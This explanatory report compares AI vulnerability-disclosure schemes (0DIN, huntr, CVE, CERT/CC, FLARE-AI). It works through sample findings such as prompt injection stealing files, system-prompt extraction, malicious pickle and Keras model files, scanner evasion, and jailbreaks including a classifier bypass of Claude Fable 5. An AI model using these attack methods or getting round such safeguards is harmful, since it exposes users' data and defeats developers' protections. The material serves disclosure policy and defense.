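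The hidden instructions (B) are a clear case of prompt extraction, and the "N/A" marks mean that 0DIN would probably pay nothing for them. If the prompt contains a password, the finder could try to report a read violation, because 0DIN gives API keys, which work much like passwords, as an example of data that an application shouldn't disclose. But a single company's chatbot may not be widely used enough to qualify.

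The stolen files (C) fit the rules best. The theft is a read violation, worth $1,000 to $5,000 if the agent is popular. The amount would depend partly on how 0DIN viewed the user's request for a summary. Eddings classes an attack that starts when the victim visits a page as a medium-severity "passive trigger". But he also gives a zero-click example, rated high, in which the user only asks an agent to review a page containing hidden instructions. 0DIN has published a similar finding, in which instructions in an email made Mistral's Le Chat leak data.

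0DIN would almost certainly reject the model that runs code (D). It isn't a model bug, because the fault is in the file or the software that loads it. It isn't an application bug either, because the attack doesn't start with a prompt injection. It also differs from an interpreter jailbreak, in which the user prompts a working model to run code.

The résumé rankings (E) fit none of the classes because the tester didn't bypass or inject anything. An employer might well say that a model should never rank people by name, but that only sounds like a security boundary. An applicant who hid an instruction in a résumé would have a better claim, because planting misleading data in what a model reads is content manipulation, which 0DIN prices at $5,000.

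## huntr: exploitable code, judged with the maintainer

0DIN would almost certainly reject the model file that runs code (D), but huntr has a programme for such files. Until the summer of 2026, huntr also paid for flaws in the open-source software that people use to build and run AI. Adam Nygate founded huntr in 2020 as a bounty site for open-source projects in general. According to Protect AI, it quickly became the world's fifth-largest CNA. Protect AI bought the site in 2023 and restricted it to AI.

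The restriction applied to products more than to flaws. After the sale, huntr tentatively described an AI vulnerability as one that could directly let someone read or change a model or its training data without permission. It offered up to ten times the usual bounty for these but kept paying for traditional software flaws in AI projects.

Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, collected 6,427 huntr reports from before and after the sale. Path traversal, the same mistake as in AVID's DB-GPT record, was the most common type in AI projects, at 11.3%. Poor access control came second, and the top five had little in common with expert lists of machine-learning risks. Huntr accepted only flaws in code, so its reports could hardly have shown exploitable mistakes anywhere else. They are therefore weak evidence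 for NVIDIA's view that such mistakes are in the software surrounding the model.

### What the open-source programme accepted

In 2025, huntr's *Participation Guidelines* required finders to demonstrate a flaw in a listed project's code on a copy they had installed themselves. Huntr rejected attacks on live websites and on copies hosted by someone else, as well as flaws in demonstration code and anything to do with leaked keys.

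The flaw also needed a realistic impact. Huntr suggested that finders ask whether anyone was likely to exploit it in the wild, and whether it affected a significant percentage of the project's users. The CVE definition sets no minimum number of users, so a flaw in a rarely used option could qualify for a CVE ID and still fall short of huntr's standard.

Huntr usually marked less serious problems "informational", which in effect meant no bounty, unless the maintainer asked to validate them. These problems included missing limits on how often a user can send requests, and ways to get a paid plan for free that had no security implications. For several problems, the label depended on where the attacker was. For example, a flaw that let someone run commands through a locally installed library was informational unless an attacker could reach it remotely, or people commonly used the library in applications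 that outsiders could reach.

### Pickle files and the local library

Loading a file in Python's pickle format can run code, because the file stores an object as a series of steps for rebuilding it, and a step can call a function the file's author chose. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes model files on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that used this feature to install software giving an outsider control of the computer.

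Even so, huntr treated "local libraries that allow Pickle files to be loaded" as informational. It made an exception for libraries with a built-in server that let remote users run code by uploading a pickle file.

Suppose a researcher downloads a model and opens it with a library on her laptop. She chose the file, and the library loaded it the way pickle normally does. If the same library runs as a server that accepts uploads, a stranger can choose the file without the machine owner's approval. The damage could be identical in both cases, but only the second was likely to earn a bounty.

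The rule spared maintainers a stream of identical reports, since any library that loads pickle files has the same problem and can't fully remove it without dropping the format. It is less convincing as a guide to harm, because it excluded cases where people download a model and load it themselves, and Rapid7's malicious files were aimed at those people.

### The maintainer first, then huntr

Huntr invited the maintainer of the open-source project to judge each report. It said it deferred to maintainers because they are often volunteers working alone or in small teams. If the maintainer accepted the flaw, the finder received a bounty and, where appropriate, the flaw received a CVE ID. Huntr also paid maintainers who fixed flaws, so accepting a report could earn them money.

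If the maintainer didn't respond, huntr judged the report itself within 45 days. Reports went into the queue for publication after 90 days, though maintainers could ask for more time.

Huntr also said it would generally respect a maintainer's decision against a CVE ID, but reserved the right to overrule it if the flaw posed a significant security risk to a large number of users. The guidelines don't specify what counts as a large number, or whether huntr would defer as much to a maintainer who denied that the flaw existed as to one who accepted it but thought it too minor for a CVE ID. This policy gave the developer a larger role than 0DIN does, but not a complete veto.

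Ayala and Garcia found that AI reports took 85.7 days to review on average, and reviewers finished only about 3% within a month. Of the AI vulnerabilities with a severity rating, 49.5% remained unfixed after disclosure, compared with 0.3% in other projects. Ayala and Garcia take the gap as a sign that AI flaws are harder to patch.

The difference in fixes may also reflect when the reports were published. The AI reports date from after the 2023 sale and the others from before it, so maintainers had longer to fix the older flaws. Huntr also said at the time of the sale that it wanted to be able to publish reports when a maintainer was uncooperative or unresponsive. If it had previously published mostly where maintainers cooperated, the older reports would show more fixes.

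Ayala and Garcia found that 44.4% of the CVE IDs in the AI reports they studied were missing from the US National Vulnerability Database.

### The model-file programme

Huntr runs a separate programme for model files. Huntr's *Submit a Model Format vulnerability* defines its subject as a security flaw that arises from the way a file format stores a model. It names two broad categories, and invites reports that fit neither:

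- **Deserialization** flaws let an attacker's code in while software rebuilds the model from the file.
- **Backdoors** are malicious functions that someone has deliberately hidden inside the model.

The programme does not exclude files that a user loads locally. By May 2026 huntr listed 56 file formats, offering $4,000 for seven of them and $1,500 for the rest. It offered $4,000 for SafeTensors, which is designed to hold no runnable code, and $1,500 for pickle. The difference is probably because a hidden program is more surprising in a SafeTensors file, but huntr also offered $4,000 for Joblib, which is built on pickle.

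Huntr doesn't promise a CVE ID or a publication date for these findings, which mainly go into Guardian, Protect AI's scanner, which checks models on Hugging Face. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company added more than 200 of them to the scanner. Palo Alto Networks, the security company that acquired huntr in July 2025, also publishes a list that rates public models as safe, suspicious or unsafe. Its *Reporting New Threats* explains that many of the issues the company detects fall outside traditional software vulnerabilities. Anyone can dispute a rating, but the company decides what its scanner flags.

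This business helps explain why huntr pays for ways to evade a scanner. Many model files are archives, and an attacker can exploit careless unpacking to place a file outside its intended folder. *Pivoting Archive Slip Bugs into High-Value AI/ML Bounties*, published by huntr, calls that trick "basically dead for bounty purposes" on its own, because huntr's scanner catches the obvious versions. It lists tricks that evade the scanner as high-value, alongside backdoors and code that runs when a model is loaded. An evasion presumably has to hide something harmful, but huntr is paying partly for the evasion itself.

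Under the CVE rule on imperfect detection, such an evasion would not normally get an ID. Both positions are reasonable, because a scanner's owner can use each new trick to improve the product. But CNAs don't apply the rule uniformly, and some bypasses of picklescan, for example, have CVE IDs.

### CVE-2025-1550 in Keras

Keras is an open-source library for building models. Its .keras files are archives containing a model's weights, metadata and a description of the model's structure, which Keras uses to rebuild the model. In *Inside CVE-2025-1550*, Akçam explains that he chose Keras as a target for huntr's model-file programme. He found that a doctored description could make Keras call Python functions chosen by an attacker while it loaded the file.

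The attack worked even with Keras's "safe mode" on. According to OSV's *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality*, that setting is meant to reject Python code embedded in a model. JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* describes an earlier flaw, CVE-2024-3660, that involved such code. Akçam's method didn't need embedded code, because the description could name functions already on the victim's computer.

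Google, acting as the CNA, treated the flaw as a vulnerability. It reserved the ID on 21 February 2025, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), and GCVE (2025) gives 11 March as the publication date. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025) lists Keras versions from 3.0.0 to before 3.8.0 as affected, so users could protect themselves by updating. Huntr says Akçam found the flaw before Google filed the CVE. But Tenable's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025) references the Keras code change and a write-up by a group called Tower of Hanoi, so someone else may have found it independently.

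Scorers disagreed about how serious it was. INCIBE lists a score of 9.8 out of 10 under CVSS version 3 and 7.3 under version 4. The scoring method changed between versions, but so did the assumptions about the attack. The 9.8 is based on a remote attack that needs no help from the victim, while the 7.3 is based on a local attack in which the victim takes an active part. Huntr's pickle rule depends on much the same question of whether a stranger's file counts as a remote attack if the victim has to open it.

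Under huntr's open-source rules, the Keras finding might have been classed as informational, because Keras is a library that people install locally. Google's decision to assign it an ID is easier to defend than an ID for pickle would be, because pickle doesn't limit what loading a file can do. Keras's safe mode did, and a specific mistake in the code broke that limit.

OSV describes a later attack that bypassed the fix by misusing functions built into Keras, letting a malicious model overwrite files and, in many cases, run code. The bypass received its own identifier, CVE-2025-8747, according to Corgea's *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality*. The CNA did not dismiss it on the grounds that safe mode is an "inherently imperfect" technique.

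### The end of the open-source programme

Huntr stopped taking reports on open-source software on 30 June 2026 and locked the existing ones on 31 July. It promised to keep private any report it had not fully processed by then, and said it would pay no further bounties. It advised maintainers to move to other services, such as GitHub's security advisories.

One of its main reasons was to spare maintainers the work of checking reports. The Apache Software Foundation had already announced, in *huntr.com discontinued*, that it would no longer accept reports through huntr because "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". Many people now write reports with the help of language models, and Apache found those from huntr especially sloppy. Finders can still report directly to Apache after checking their claim against the project's security model, but they receive no bounty.

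Keeping unfinished reports private protects projects from attackers who might read them, but it also removes the pressure of the 90-day rule. A maintainer who had ignored a valid report until the lock no longer has to worry that huntr will publish it, and the project's users may never hear of the flaw unless the finder reports it elsewhere.

The model-file programme survived, at least for now. In June, huntr promised ample notice before any change and a decision on every pending report. By August, it had dropped both promises from its FAQ and written that the programme was "staying put" while huntr waited for the results of the launch.

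### Contests with their own rules

Huntr now concentrates on contests that give participants an AI agent in a sandbox and a list of things to make it do. Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* explains that software detects when a prompt gets past a guardrail and achieves the objective. Participants can ask huntr's staff to check a result, but no maintainer takes part.

The first contest, huntr's *Hack AskNova* (2026), used an agent for a fictional stockbroker. Participants won by getting it to buy shares beyond their credit limit, sell shares they didn't own, or show at least five of another customer's trades. Huntr's *Inside Job* (2026), which closed on 14 September, accepted disclosure of two agents' internal tool names and of a secret left in a document. A practice contest, huntr's *Spill the Toolbox* (2026), had one of the same tool-name objectives and offered no money.

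huntr now accepts bypassed guardrails, but the guardrails in these contests protect data, money and secrets. None of the objectives is to extract forbidden knowledge. Some objectives cover information that other programmes consider trivial. Microsoft excludes prompt extraction from its bounty, for instance, while huntr rewards disclosing a list of tool names because, under its briefing, the agent must never reveal them.

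Huntr avoids arguments over an agent's intended behaviour by defining that behaviour itself. But the agent exists only in the contest, so a win is weak evidence about any particular product, and there is no customer to warn and nothing to assign a CVE ID to. Some prizes go to whoever uses the fewest tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), which rewards ingenuity more than the discovery of serious harm.

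Finders also have less control over the results. huntr's *Participation Terms* make its decisions on prizes final. Participants assign their rights in a finding to Palo Alto Networks and agree not to disclose it to any third party, although the company may share it. These terms appear to cover the model-file programme too, so a finder might need permission to tell the maintainer of the software that loads the file.

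### The five findings under the old and new rules

The open-source programme would have rejected the drug recipe (A), because a role-play doesn't expose a mistake in code. The recipe wouldn't have won any of the three contests either.

Huntr would also have rejected the hidden instructions (B) under the old rules, since a company's chatbot is a live system. If they contained a password, the exclusion for secrets would have been another obstacle. *Inside Job* paid for something very similar, but only from huntr's own agents, not from a real company's chatbot.

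The stolen files (C) could have qualified if the agent was a listed open-source project and the finder had demonstrated the theft on a self-hosted copy. The finder would also have needed to identify a flaw in the code, such as a missing check before the agent sends files out, because otherwise the maintainer could have blamed the model. The contests have included similar cases, but not this one. In *Hack AskNova*, the person typing is the thief, whereas in (C) the user is the victim and the instructions come from a web page.

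Under huntr's earlier programme, which closed in June, whether the model that runs code (D) counted as a flaw depended on the file's format and who supplied it. The model-file programme would still consider the file, but probably only if it used a new method or evaded the scanner, because huntr would learn nothing from an ordinary malicious pickle.

Huntr would have rejected the résumé rankings (E) because they involve neither a code flaw nor an attacker. Its contests have not included a similar case so far. An instruction hidden in a résumé would suit the contest format well, and huntr could make it an objective without asking any employer or developer whether it counts as a vulnerability.

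## The proposal to count any breach of stated or implied policy, judged by outsiders

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed defining a real product's intended behaviour in advance, much as huntr does for its contest agents. Each developer would publish its system's purpose and limits, anyone could report behaviour that contradicts that document, and an independent panel would hear appeals. A later proposal, from a larger group that includes Ghosh, also covers unwritten policies.

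### Why bias and ordinary mistakes need another word

Cattell and colleagues use "flaw" to mean unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope. They wanted a new term because bias, as in the résumé rankings (E), generally fails the CVE Program's impact test. The CVE definition they quote leaves out the policy test, but that test covers only security policies anyway.

Unreliable output fits badly for a different reason. Everyone expects a model to make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed emails may call only for routine retraining, but a repeatable method of getting past the filter is worth reporting. Some failures are unacceptable even once. Somebody therefore has to decide, case by case, how many failures amount to a flaw.

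Cattell and colleagues also imagine that an independent auditor certifies a model as unbiased, but the model turns out to be biased against a group the auditor never examined. Its users need to know so they can change how they rely on it, and the developer needs a chance to correct it.

### What developers would have to write down

The proposal would have developers add two sections to the model card, a public document that describes a model's purpose, performance and limits.

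**Intent** contains a mission statement and, where possible, precise measures. One example in the paper is a promise that images will be safe for work, safe for children and free of demographic bias. Another is that a malware detector will wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless files and miss 10% of malicious ones for every customer with more than 100 endpoints, such as laptops. A customer can check the second promise by counting errors, but people can disagree about what counts as bias in the first.

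**Scope** lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within the next year. For example, the developer might state that a language model has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope. The same behaviour can therefore be a flaw in one system and not in another. Hate speech would be a flaw in a product whose developer adds a filter and promises in the product's card to block it, but not in a bare language model whose card includes a warning that it can produce hate speech.

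A general-purpose model has too many uses to list, so Cattell and colleagues add a "common use" clause. If enough people use a model for something its model card doesn't mention, the developer would add that use at a regular review, and finders could then report flaws in it. The paper expresses the threshold as X% of users or Y deployments, without specifying X or Y.

### How an appeal would work

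A finder would submit inputs with the model's outputs and argue that the outputs contradict the card. The developer would check whether the evidence supports the claim, then decide whether the behaviour violates the intent and falls within the scope. It could also ask for more data, or reject the report if the examples looked statistically unrepresentative. The finder could appeal any rejection to the panel.

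The panel could ask for the developer's private data and review it without showing it to the finder. This would help when only the developer knows how often a model fails across all its users. If the data didn't refute the report, the panel would recognise the flaw, and the developer would start work on it. If a report concerned a common use missing from the card, the panel could also recommend temporary protections or public disclosure.

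Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that this differs significantly from the CVE system, in which vendors can assign IDs for their own products. They expect finders and developers to settle most cases without the panel. The scheme would depend on developers joining voluntarily, and their main incentive would be hearing about problems before somebody exploits them.

### From written policies to implied ones

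*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a proposal with 34 authors. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) credits that proposal and two earlier works, including Cattell and colleagues' paper, for its definition of a flaw. That definition closely follows the second half of the CVE definition, which VulDB, another vulnerability database, quotes in full.

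| CVE definition of a vulnerability | FLARE-AI definition of a flaw | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| "one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited" | No equivalent | A finder needs neither an underlying mistake nor a possible attacker |
| "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability" | No equivalent | The damage can be of any kind |
| "a set of conditions or behaviors" | The same | None |
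| "allows the violation of" | "allow the violation of" | None: in both, a violation only has to be possible |
| "an explicit or implicit" | The same | None: unwritten policies count in both |
| "security policy" | A policy related to "safety, security, or other undesirable effects" of using the system | Content rules and expectations of fairness or accuracy can count |

Most of the widening comes from the last row. A CNA that already treats the CVE policy test as an alternative to the impact test would only have to drop the word "security" to get close to the FLARE-AI definition. "Other undesirable effects" has no clear limit. Neither definition specifies whose policy counts, which is a bigger problem for the wider one. A camera's maker and owner both want to keep strangers out, but a developer, an employer and a job applicant may expect different things from a model that ranks résumés.

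The two proposals also differ on whether a finder can appeal to an expectation that the developer never published. The FLARE-AI definition allows this, while Cattell and colleagues' definition uses the developer's own document as the standard, supplemented by the common-use clause.

The 2025 proposal includes a standard report template. Finders would name the system, give timestamps, explain how to reproduce the flaw and identify the policy it violates. For a flaw in a model's output, they would also report how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, finders would follow good-faith rules in their research, such as doing no harm to users and safeguarding their privacy.

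*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes a different template, for a separate AI vulnerability database. Its 15 fields include the root cause and a severity score, but not the policy violated. This template suits an engineer who has already diagnosed the problem. An outsider testing a closed model often can't tell whether the training data or a hidden instruction caused an answer, but can usually say which policy the answer violated.

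Longpre and Appel would send the reports to a new Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including data providers, model developers, app makers and government agencies, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the period before publication and help handle requests for more time. This is close to what CERT/CC does for software. The centre would sort and route reports, but Longpre and Appel don't describe it as ruling on appeals, so outside judgement is mainly Cattell and colleagues' idea.

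### The OLMo trial at DEF CON

Cattell and colleagues planned to test their framework in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined with WildGuard, a second model that screens out harmful requests and answers. The model card contained deliberately unachievable claims, including that OLMo supported all common uses of language models.

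Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports. A panel judged whether each problem was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the card. The panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 fund. McGregor and colleagues don't give the number of accepted reports, but say the panel sent most submissions back at the first stage as insignificant. Usually the participant had shown one example of a known type of failure rather than a systematic problem.

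The panel members came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases and improve their reports. Longpre and colleagues later wrote that an independent panel had mediated disputes, but McGregor and colleagues describe it as a "vendor panel". The trial is therefore good evidence on judging flaws against a developer's documentation, but weak evidence on having outsiders judge them.

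The panel changed its rules during the first day. Many participants were used to security bounties, in which one working exploit is enough, and they submitted single jailbreak prompts. The panel introduced a $50 award for interesting single prompts and kept $500 for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, so the panel stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the day. One security engineer found both the early rejections and the later change frustrating, but he learned to demonstrate broader failures and earned $2,350.

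A policy researcher read the claim about common uses as covering legal advice, then showed that OLMo gave such advice readily and sometimes made things up. The panel responded by changing the card to rule out legal advice. Another Allen Institute document already did so, but the participants hadn't seen it. McGregor and colleagues say the change makes it much less likely that responsible users will repeat known incidents in which lawyers filed invented case law. That seems optimistic, because a disclaimer doesn't stop the model from answering and helps only people who read it.

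The panel also had trouble identifying what it was testing. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a refusal itself. OLMo could still answer, which made jailbreaks easier. The panel discovered this setting while processing reports, and participants could not have known about it. Some of the failures therefore came from how the organisers had connected the two models.

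Other decisions required knowledge that few software reviewers have. Whether an answer was harmful could depend on the user's purpose or on local law, and panel members had to work out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. The organisers had also assembled the event in three months from four separate software tools. One part that worked well was a log of every prompt and answer, which prevented participants from reporting only their successful attempts.

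### Why one example is rarely enough

A report about a model's output is usually a claim about how often something happens. Google has described how hard it is to check a bug that may appear only once in a hundred tries.

Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer in 1% of independent tries. It behaves properly on any one try with probability 0.99, and on *n* tries in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. A reviewer who wants a 95% chance of seeing the bad answer at least once needs

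1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

So 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, which means *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or about 298.1. The reviewer therefore needs 299 tries. A reviewer who stops after ten will miss the behaviour about 90% of the time, and one who stops after 100 will still miss it about 37% of the time.

The calculation assumes that each try is independent and that the rate stays the same, so the reviewer should start a new conversation each time and use the same model version. The settings must also allow the answers to vary. If the developer changes the model halfway through, the result describes neither version.

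Seeing the behaviour once doesn't establish how common it is either. One bad answer in 299 tries is compatible with a true rate from below 0.01% to nearly 2%. A finder who submits a single screenshot without the number of attempts shows the developer that the behaviour is possible, but not whether it is rare.

Showing that a model is biased requires a comparison. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 pairs of résumés that are identical except for the name, and the model prefers name A to name B in 540 of them. A model choosing at random would prefer name A between about 469 and 531 times in 95% of such tests, so 540 is fairly good evidence of a real preference. The same share in a test of 50 pairs, which is 27, would be very weak evidence.

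One occurrence is enough to establish some flaws. If a chatbot reveals a working password once, the company has to replace the password, even if the next 298 tries reveal nothing. A rule that accepted only systematic failures would wrongly reject a report of that leak.

### Too many reports, vague policies and narrow documents

A wider definition brings in more reports, and each one takes longer to judge. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each submission to "a mini-peer review". Google received just over 140 reports in the first year of its bounty for generative AI, while the OLMo panel received 200 in two days. The growth in AI-assisted reports makes this harder, because the capacity to check them doesn't grow automatically, as Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026).

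AI may not yet be able to check reports reliably. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek and a smaller specialised model on a collection of 9,942 published bounty reports. The models did well on valid reports but often accepted invalid ones. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer that tends to accept reports would do little to reduce the queue.

Cattell and colleagues propose that software automatically check that the reported behaviour exists and rerun the test on later versions of the model. McGregor and colleagues recommend doing checks that take little effort before those that take more, and using a reputation system to filter out people who submit bad reports. These measures should help with false and careless claims, but they help less with a genuine result whose importance is disputed, because somebody still has to read the argument.

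The wider definition also relies on vague policies. Longpre and colleagues concede that deciding what is reportable "involves normative choices about acceptable AI behavior", and that others may dispute their choices. Their sample report describes an attack that extracted part of an OpenAI model's weights, in breach of an "implicit expectation" that the weights stay private. OpenAI would hardly object to that expectation, but people would find it much harder to agree that a chatbot shouldn't flatter its users.

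The existing system isn't especially clear either. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* criticises developers for grading jailbreak reports themselves with "opaque rubrics". It recommends that they share their rubrics and proposes a third-party clearinghouse to evaluate reports. A published rubric would make it easier to predict what counts as a flaw, even under a broad definition.

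Developers could avoid findings by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues note that Mistral's card for one of its base models, which other companies adapt for their own products, was too sparse for their process. A company with an ambitious card, like OLMo's, would get many more reports than one with a vague card. The common-use clause would partly prevent this, because a developer couldn't permanently exclude something that a large share of its customers do. But that protection depends on who measures use and on the threshold for common use, which the proposal doesn't set.

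McGregor and colleagues are less concerned about narrow documentation. They suggest that developers list the uses they support and treat the rest as not permitted, at least in part. A developer that can't judge reports about medical advice, for example, should prohibit that use and train the model to refuse it. This is reasonable if the model does refuse. If the developer only adds a sentence to the card, it removes the flaw from its records without changing what happens to users.

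The FLARE-AI definition makes this kind of escape harder, because an implied policy can still apply despite a disclaimer. It also makes the standard less predictable, because an unwritten rule gives the panel more discretion. Since developers can manipulate a written rule, neither proposal fully solves both problems.

### Adoption since 2025

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, is the most developed attempt to put these ideas into practice. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting schemes and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. OpenAI's security form had seven fields and MITRE's incident form had 53. People who submitted reports wanted short forms, while those who received them wanted more detail. Only three of the 12 schemes allowed anonymous reports.

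FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to 30. It asks whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it, then sorts the report into one of four types:

| | Someone could misuse it | No malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| **It has already caused harm** | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| **It has not yet caused harm** | Vulnerability | Hazard |

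A finder can start a report without deciding which of these words applies. FLARE-AI asks separately whether a report involves child sexual abuse material and directs such reports to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting them.

FLARE-AI's public demonstration opened on 1 July 2026. At that stage FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the system increases reporting or speeds up triage. It could make triage harder, because one submission can reach many recipients.

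Agreeing to receive reports is also a much smaller commitment than accepting the definition. OpenAI could receive a FLARE-AI report about a jailbreak and still apply its own rules to it. The most ambitious part of the 2024 proposal was to let an independent panel overrule developers' decisions on flaw reports, and no major developer appears to have agreed to that.

### The five findings under the wider definition

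The drug recipe (A) is a flaw under the FLARE-AI definition if the developer bans such recipes, because the policy concerns safety. FLARE-AI would class it as a vulnerability. Under Cattell and colleagues' proposal, the result depends on whether the developer promises in the model card to block drug recipes, and how reliably. The OLMo panel might have paid $50 for the conversation on the first day. After that, the finder would have needed to show that the role-play got past WildGuard more generally.

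Whether revealing the hidden instructions (B) counts as a flaw also depends on what the company promised. If its card says that users can't see the system prompt, revealing even advice on tone breaks that promise. Without such a promise, a finder could still argue that everyone expects a chatbot to keep a password secret, but that argument is weak for advice on tone.

The theft of files (C) violates an obvious implied policy, so it is a flaw under the FLARE-AI definition. It might not be one under Cattell and colleagues' proposal if the agent's card put prompt injection out of scope. The finder could then appeal, arguing that summarising web pages is a common use. Even if the panel accepted the exclusion, it would have a strong reason to recommend disclosure, because users can lose private data.

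A wider definition helps little with the model that runs code (D). That is already a security problem, and FLARE-AI could route the report to CERT/CC. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as model behaviour, which doesn't obviously include code hidden in a file, but their report template has a category for infrastructure problems. A documented warning about the format could still put the behaviour out of scope.

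The résumé rankings (E) gain the most from this proposal. Fair treatment of applicants is a plausible implied policy, and FLARE-AI would class the tester's result as a hazard, or as a real-world incident if the model had already harmed real applicants. Under Cattell and colleagues' proposal, the finder would need to show either that the model card promises fairness or that hiring is a common use, and would also need enough pairs of résumés to rule out chance. Even then, the panel might not recognise a small difference as a flaw if it fell within industry standards. The developer could also state that nobody should use the model for hiring, as the Allen Institute did for legal advice, but an employer that ignored the statement would still be using the model to rank applicants.

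## Is getting past a guardrail a vulnerability?

AVID would record the drug recipe (A), 0DIN might buy it, and a CNA would probably refuse to assign it a CVE ID. All three would accept that a developer tried to withhold some text and a user got it anyway, but they disagree about what a guardrail is.

On one view, getting past a guardrail counts as a vulnerability because the developer promised that protection. A developer that trains a model to refuse requests for drug recipes, and tells the public so, has set a policy, and anyone who defeats the guardrail has violated it. On this view, the developer can't excuse the failure by saying that every guardrail can be defeated, just as a company that sells a safe as burglar-proof can't excuse a burglary by saying that every safe can be opened.

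On the other view, a guardrail only makes unwanted behaviour less likely, so a single bypass doesn't reveal a specific mistake that an engineer could fix. The CVE clause on bypassing imperfect detection follows this reasoning, and OpenAI's CVE policy has the same effect because it excludes jailbreaks.

Both views have trouble with easy cases. If every broken refusal is a vulnerability, a model has a separate vulnerability for each rewording that succeeds. But if imperfection excuses every failure, a developer that has admitted guardrails sometimes fail could ship one that hardly works, and no failure would count as a flaw.

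### CERT/CC's two notes

CERT/CC published notes on three jailbreaks in early 2025, all of which worked by changing how a conversation was framed. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (VU#733789, 30 January 2025) calls the "Time Bandit" method a "jailbreak vulnerability". It describes the damage as a user obtaining instructions for making weapons or drugs, or mass-producing phishing emails and malware. Nobody's data was at risk, so the policy the jailbreak broke was OpenAI's rule about content.

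CERT/CC had notified OpenAI 45 days earlier. It recorded that OpenAI had mitigated the problem. An OpenAI spokesperson thanked CERT/CC for disclosing the findings and said the company was constantly working to make its models more robust "against exploits, including jailbreaks". The spokesperson did not say whether the problem was a vulnerability.

In CERT/CC's own tests, ChatGPT several times in a row removed the tester's prompt, displayed a notice that it violated the usage policies, and then answered it anyway. Some part of the system had flagged the request, but the user still got the answer. That looks like a specific mistake in how the parts worked together, rather than a filter's ordinary failure to recognise a disguised request. It should count as a flaw even for someone who expects guardrails to be imperfect, though CERT/CC didn't make this argument.

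The April note, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211), covers two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' services with almost the same wording. The first affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The second affected all of these except Meta AI. CERT/CC inferred "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems". It considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought their reach increased the risk.

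DeepSeek was the only vendor whose statement appears in the note. It said the "internal parameters" and system prompt in the reporter's example were hallucinations, so no real information had leaked. It therefore considered the finding a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and said it would keep improving the model's protections.

CERT/CC marks DeepSeek "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although it names DeepSeek among the affected services in the same note. The two entries are consistent only if the jailbreak worked and DeepSeek didn't regard that as a vulnerability.

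CERT/CC lists the status of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X as "Unknown" and writes that it received no statement from them. Elsewhere in the note, it writes that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but it doesn't name them, so readers can't tell which services were fixed.

Neither note shows a CVE ID, and CERT/CC's machine-readable record for the April note lists none. CERT/CC, itself a CNA, hasn't explained why. It may have thought that the public needed a warning but that an ID would add nothing for users of hosted services.

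### The Fable 5 dispute

The label made little difference in those two notes. But in June 2026, two of Anthropic's models were out of use for more than two weeks because of a disagreement about how much one jailbreak mattered.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, which are AI filters that block requests that look like hacking.

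Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past those safeguards. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability disclosure, to review the researchers' paper, which she described in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. It refused to review the code for security issues, but fixed the code when they asked it to. They then used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the patches.

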